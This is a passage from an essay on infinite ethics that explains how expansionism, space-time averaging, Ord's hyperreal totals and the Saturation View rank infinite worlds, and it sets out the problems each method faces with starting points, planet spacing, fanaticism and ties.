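*Expansionism* compares two worlds by adding up the welfare each contains within a region of space and time that keeps growing. One world is better if its total eventually becomes and stays higher than the other's. For example, an endless row of planets with welfare 2 each is better than one with welfare 1 each, because the totals after *n* planets are 2*n* and *n*. A local improvement also makes a world better, since 7 extra units on one planet keep its total 7 higher however far the region grows.

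*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, a conference abstract that sets out the approach, concedes that it gives moral relevance to location. This has odd results. Suppose an endless row of planets starts here, with one planet every 100 light years and welfare 10 on each. Now move them so that they are only 99 light years apart, and add a dystopia with welfare −1,000,000. Within a distance of *r* light years, the change in total welfare is about

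10*r*/99 − 10*r*/100 − 1,000,000 = *r*/990 − 1,000,000

This is positive once *r* passes 990 million light years, so expansionism ranks the new world higher, even though nobody is happier and a dystopia now exists. Moving the planets by an inch would have the same effect, but at a larger *r*. Forethought considers this a serious fault.

The starting point can matter as well. Suppose planets at positions 1, 2, 3, … on a line each have welfare 1, and planets at −1, −2, −3, … each have welfare −1. If the region grows outwards from position 0, the total is always 0, so this world is as good as an empty one. If the region grows from position 10, the total settles at 20, so the world is better than an empty one. Nothing in physics seems to make one of these positions the right place to start.

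### Averages over space and time

A second repair divides the total welfare in each growing region by the region's size and ranks worlds by the value this average approaches. Unlike the average view, which averages over people, this method averages over places and times. A world with welfare 2 in every century averages 2, and a world with welfare 1 in every century averages 1, so the first is better.

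But if the second world had a single century at 0, its average over *n* centuries would be 1 − 1/*n*, which still approaches 1, so losing a whole century's welfare would make no difference. The method also has the same trouble with moving planets as expansionism, and the added dystopia wouldn't count against the new world.

### Ord's hyperreal totals

Ord uses *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitesimal ones. Each infinite sum gets its value from the list of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the list is 1, 2, 3, …, which represents an infinite number called ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … is ω − 1. The method can therefore distinguish infinite sums that differ by either a finite or an infinite amount.

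Suppose every planet in an infinite row has 100 people, each with welfare 1 or −1. If 99 people on each planet are happy, the total is 98ω, and if 99 are miserable, it is −98ω. Counting the happy people wouldn't distinguish these worlds, because we could pair every happy person in one with a happy person in the other.

Infinite futures can also differ greatly in value. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could live forever on a finite amount of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods between spells of activity. Ord estimates that such a future might be worth about log(ω), which is infinitely less than constant flourishing.

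Giving every list a value requires a rule, called an *ultrafilter*, for which positions in the list count. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on. If the odd positions count, the sum is about ω/2, and if the even ones count, it is −ω/2. Ord treats a comparison as settled only when every ultrafilter gives the same result. This produces the same order as comparing running totals directly, but the hyperreals also measure how much better one world is than another.

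Forethought argues that this leaves too much unsettled. It compares a world whose generations have welfare 1, −2, 3, −4, and so on with one where every life is good, most with welfare 0.1 and some with much more. The second world seems clearly better because nobody in it suffers, but its total is only about ω/10, so some ultrafilters rank the first world higher.

Hyperreal totals also require a starting point in space and depend on how far apart planets are. Ord admits that the theory is fanatical, since even a one in a million chance of ω is worth more than any finite good. His best guess is that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand, which would sometimes allow us to choose an option that isn't the best.

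These faults may matter little if our choices affect only a finite region. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending the total view then let us reason as if only that region existed. They add that our actions could have predictable infinite effects in some unlikely physical scenarios, and that these cases remain unsolved.

### Infinite worlds on the Saturation View

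The Saturation View limits how much value each kind of experience can add, so even an infinite world gets a finite score. Rearranging the planets doesn't change that score, and the theory doesn't need a starting point for adding up value. In Forethought's example, a universe contains infinitely many copies of one happy life. Adding a finite number of very different happy lives makes it better, even though total welfare was already infinite. But the draft's formal definition covers only finite populations, so its treatment of infinite worlds is still a sketch.

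If every kind of good experience already exists somewhere in unlimited numbers, nothing we do can increase the universe's total value. Forethought accepts that we may well live in such a universe. If the badness of suffering has also reached its limit, preventing torture could be as pointless as creating bliss.

The Saturation View also has trouble with an example Forethought uses against the total view, which can't rank an infinite population at welfare 2 above one at welfare 1. If both populations have the same kind of experience, the Saturation View gives both the full value for that kind, unless happier experiences light a wider area. In the simplified version, the global test therefore depends only on how many kinds of life a future contains.

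In the table, "total-view order" means the barely-good future ranks first, followed by uniform bliss, the varied future, the conscious paperclip future and common-sense utopia, with the empty future and the mindless paperclip future tied for last.

| Method | Local test | Global test |
|---|---|---|
| Expansionism | Total-view order | Total-view order |
| Averaging over space and time | All seven tie | Total-view order |
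| Hyperreal totals | Total-view order | Total-view order |
| Saturation View | All seven tie if every kind is already unlimited elsewhere | Varied, then common-sense utopia and barely-good tied, then conscious paperclip, then uniform bliss, then the other two tied |

Forethought leans towards using hyperreals to break the Saturation View's ties. Each new good experience would then add an infinitesimal amount of value, even in a universe that already contained everything. The choice of ultrafilter would affect only these tie-breaks.

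But the tie-breaks may not reward variety. In the simplified version, if a kind of life already has an infinite total welfare of I, adding a finite amount W raises its value by about K²W/I², where K is the limit for that kind. If I is the same for every kind, the future with the most total welfare ranks first on the local test, so the barely-good future would come first and uniform bliss would beat the varied future. The last result is the preference for copies that MacAskill designed the theory to avoid. Variety would matter only if some kinds of life were rarer than others in the rest of the universe.
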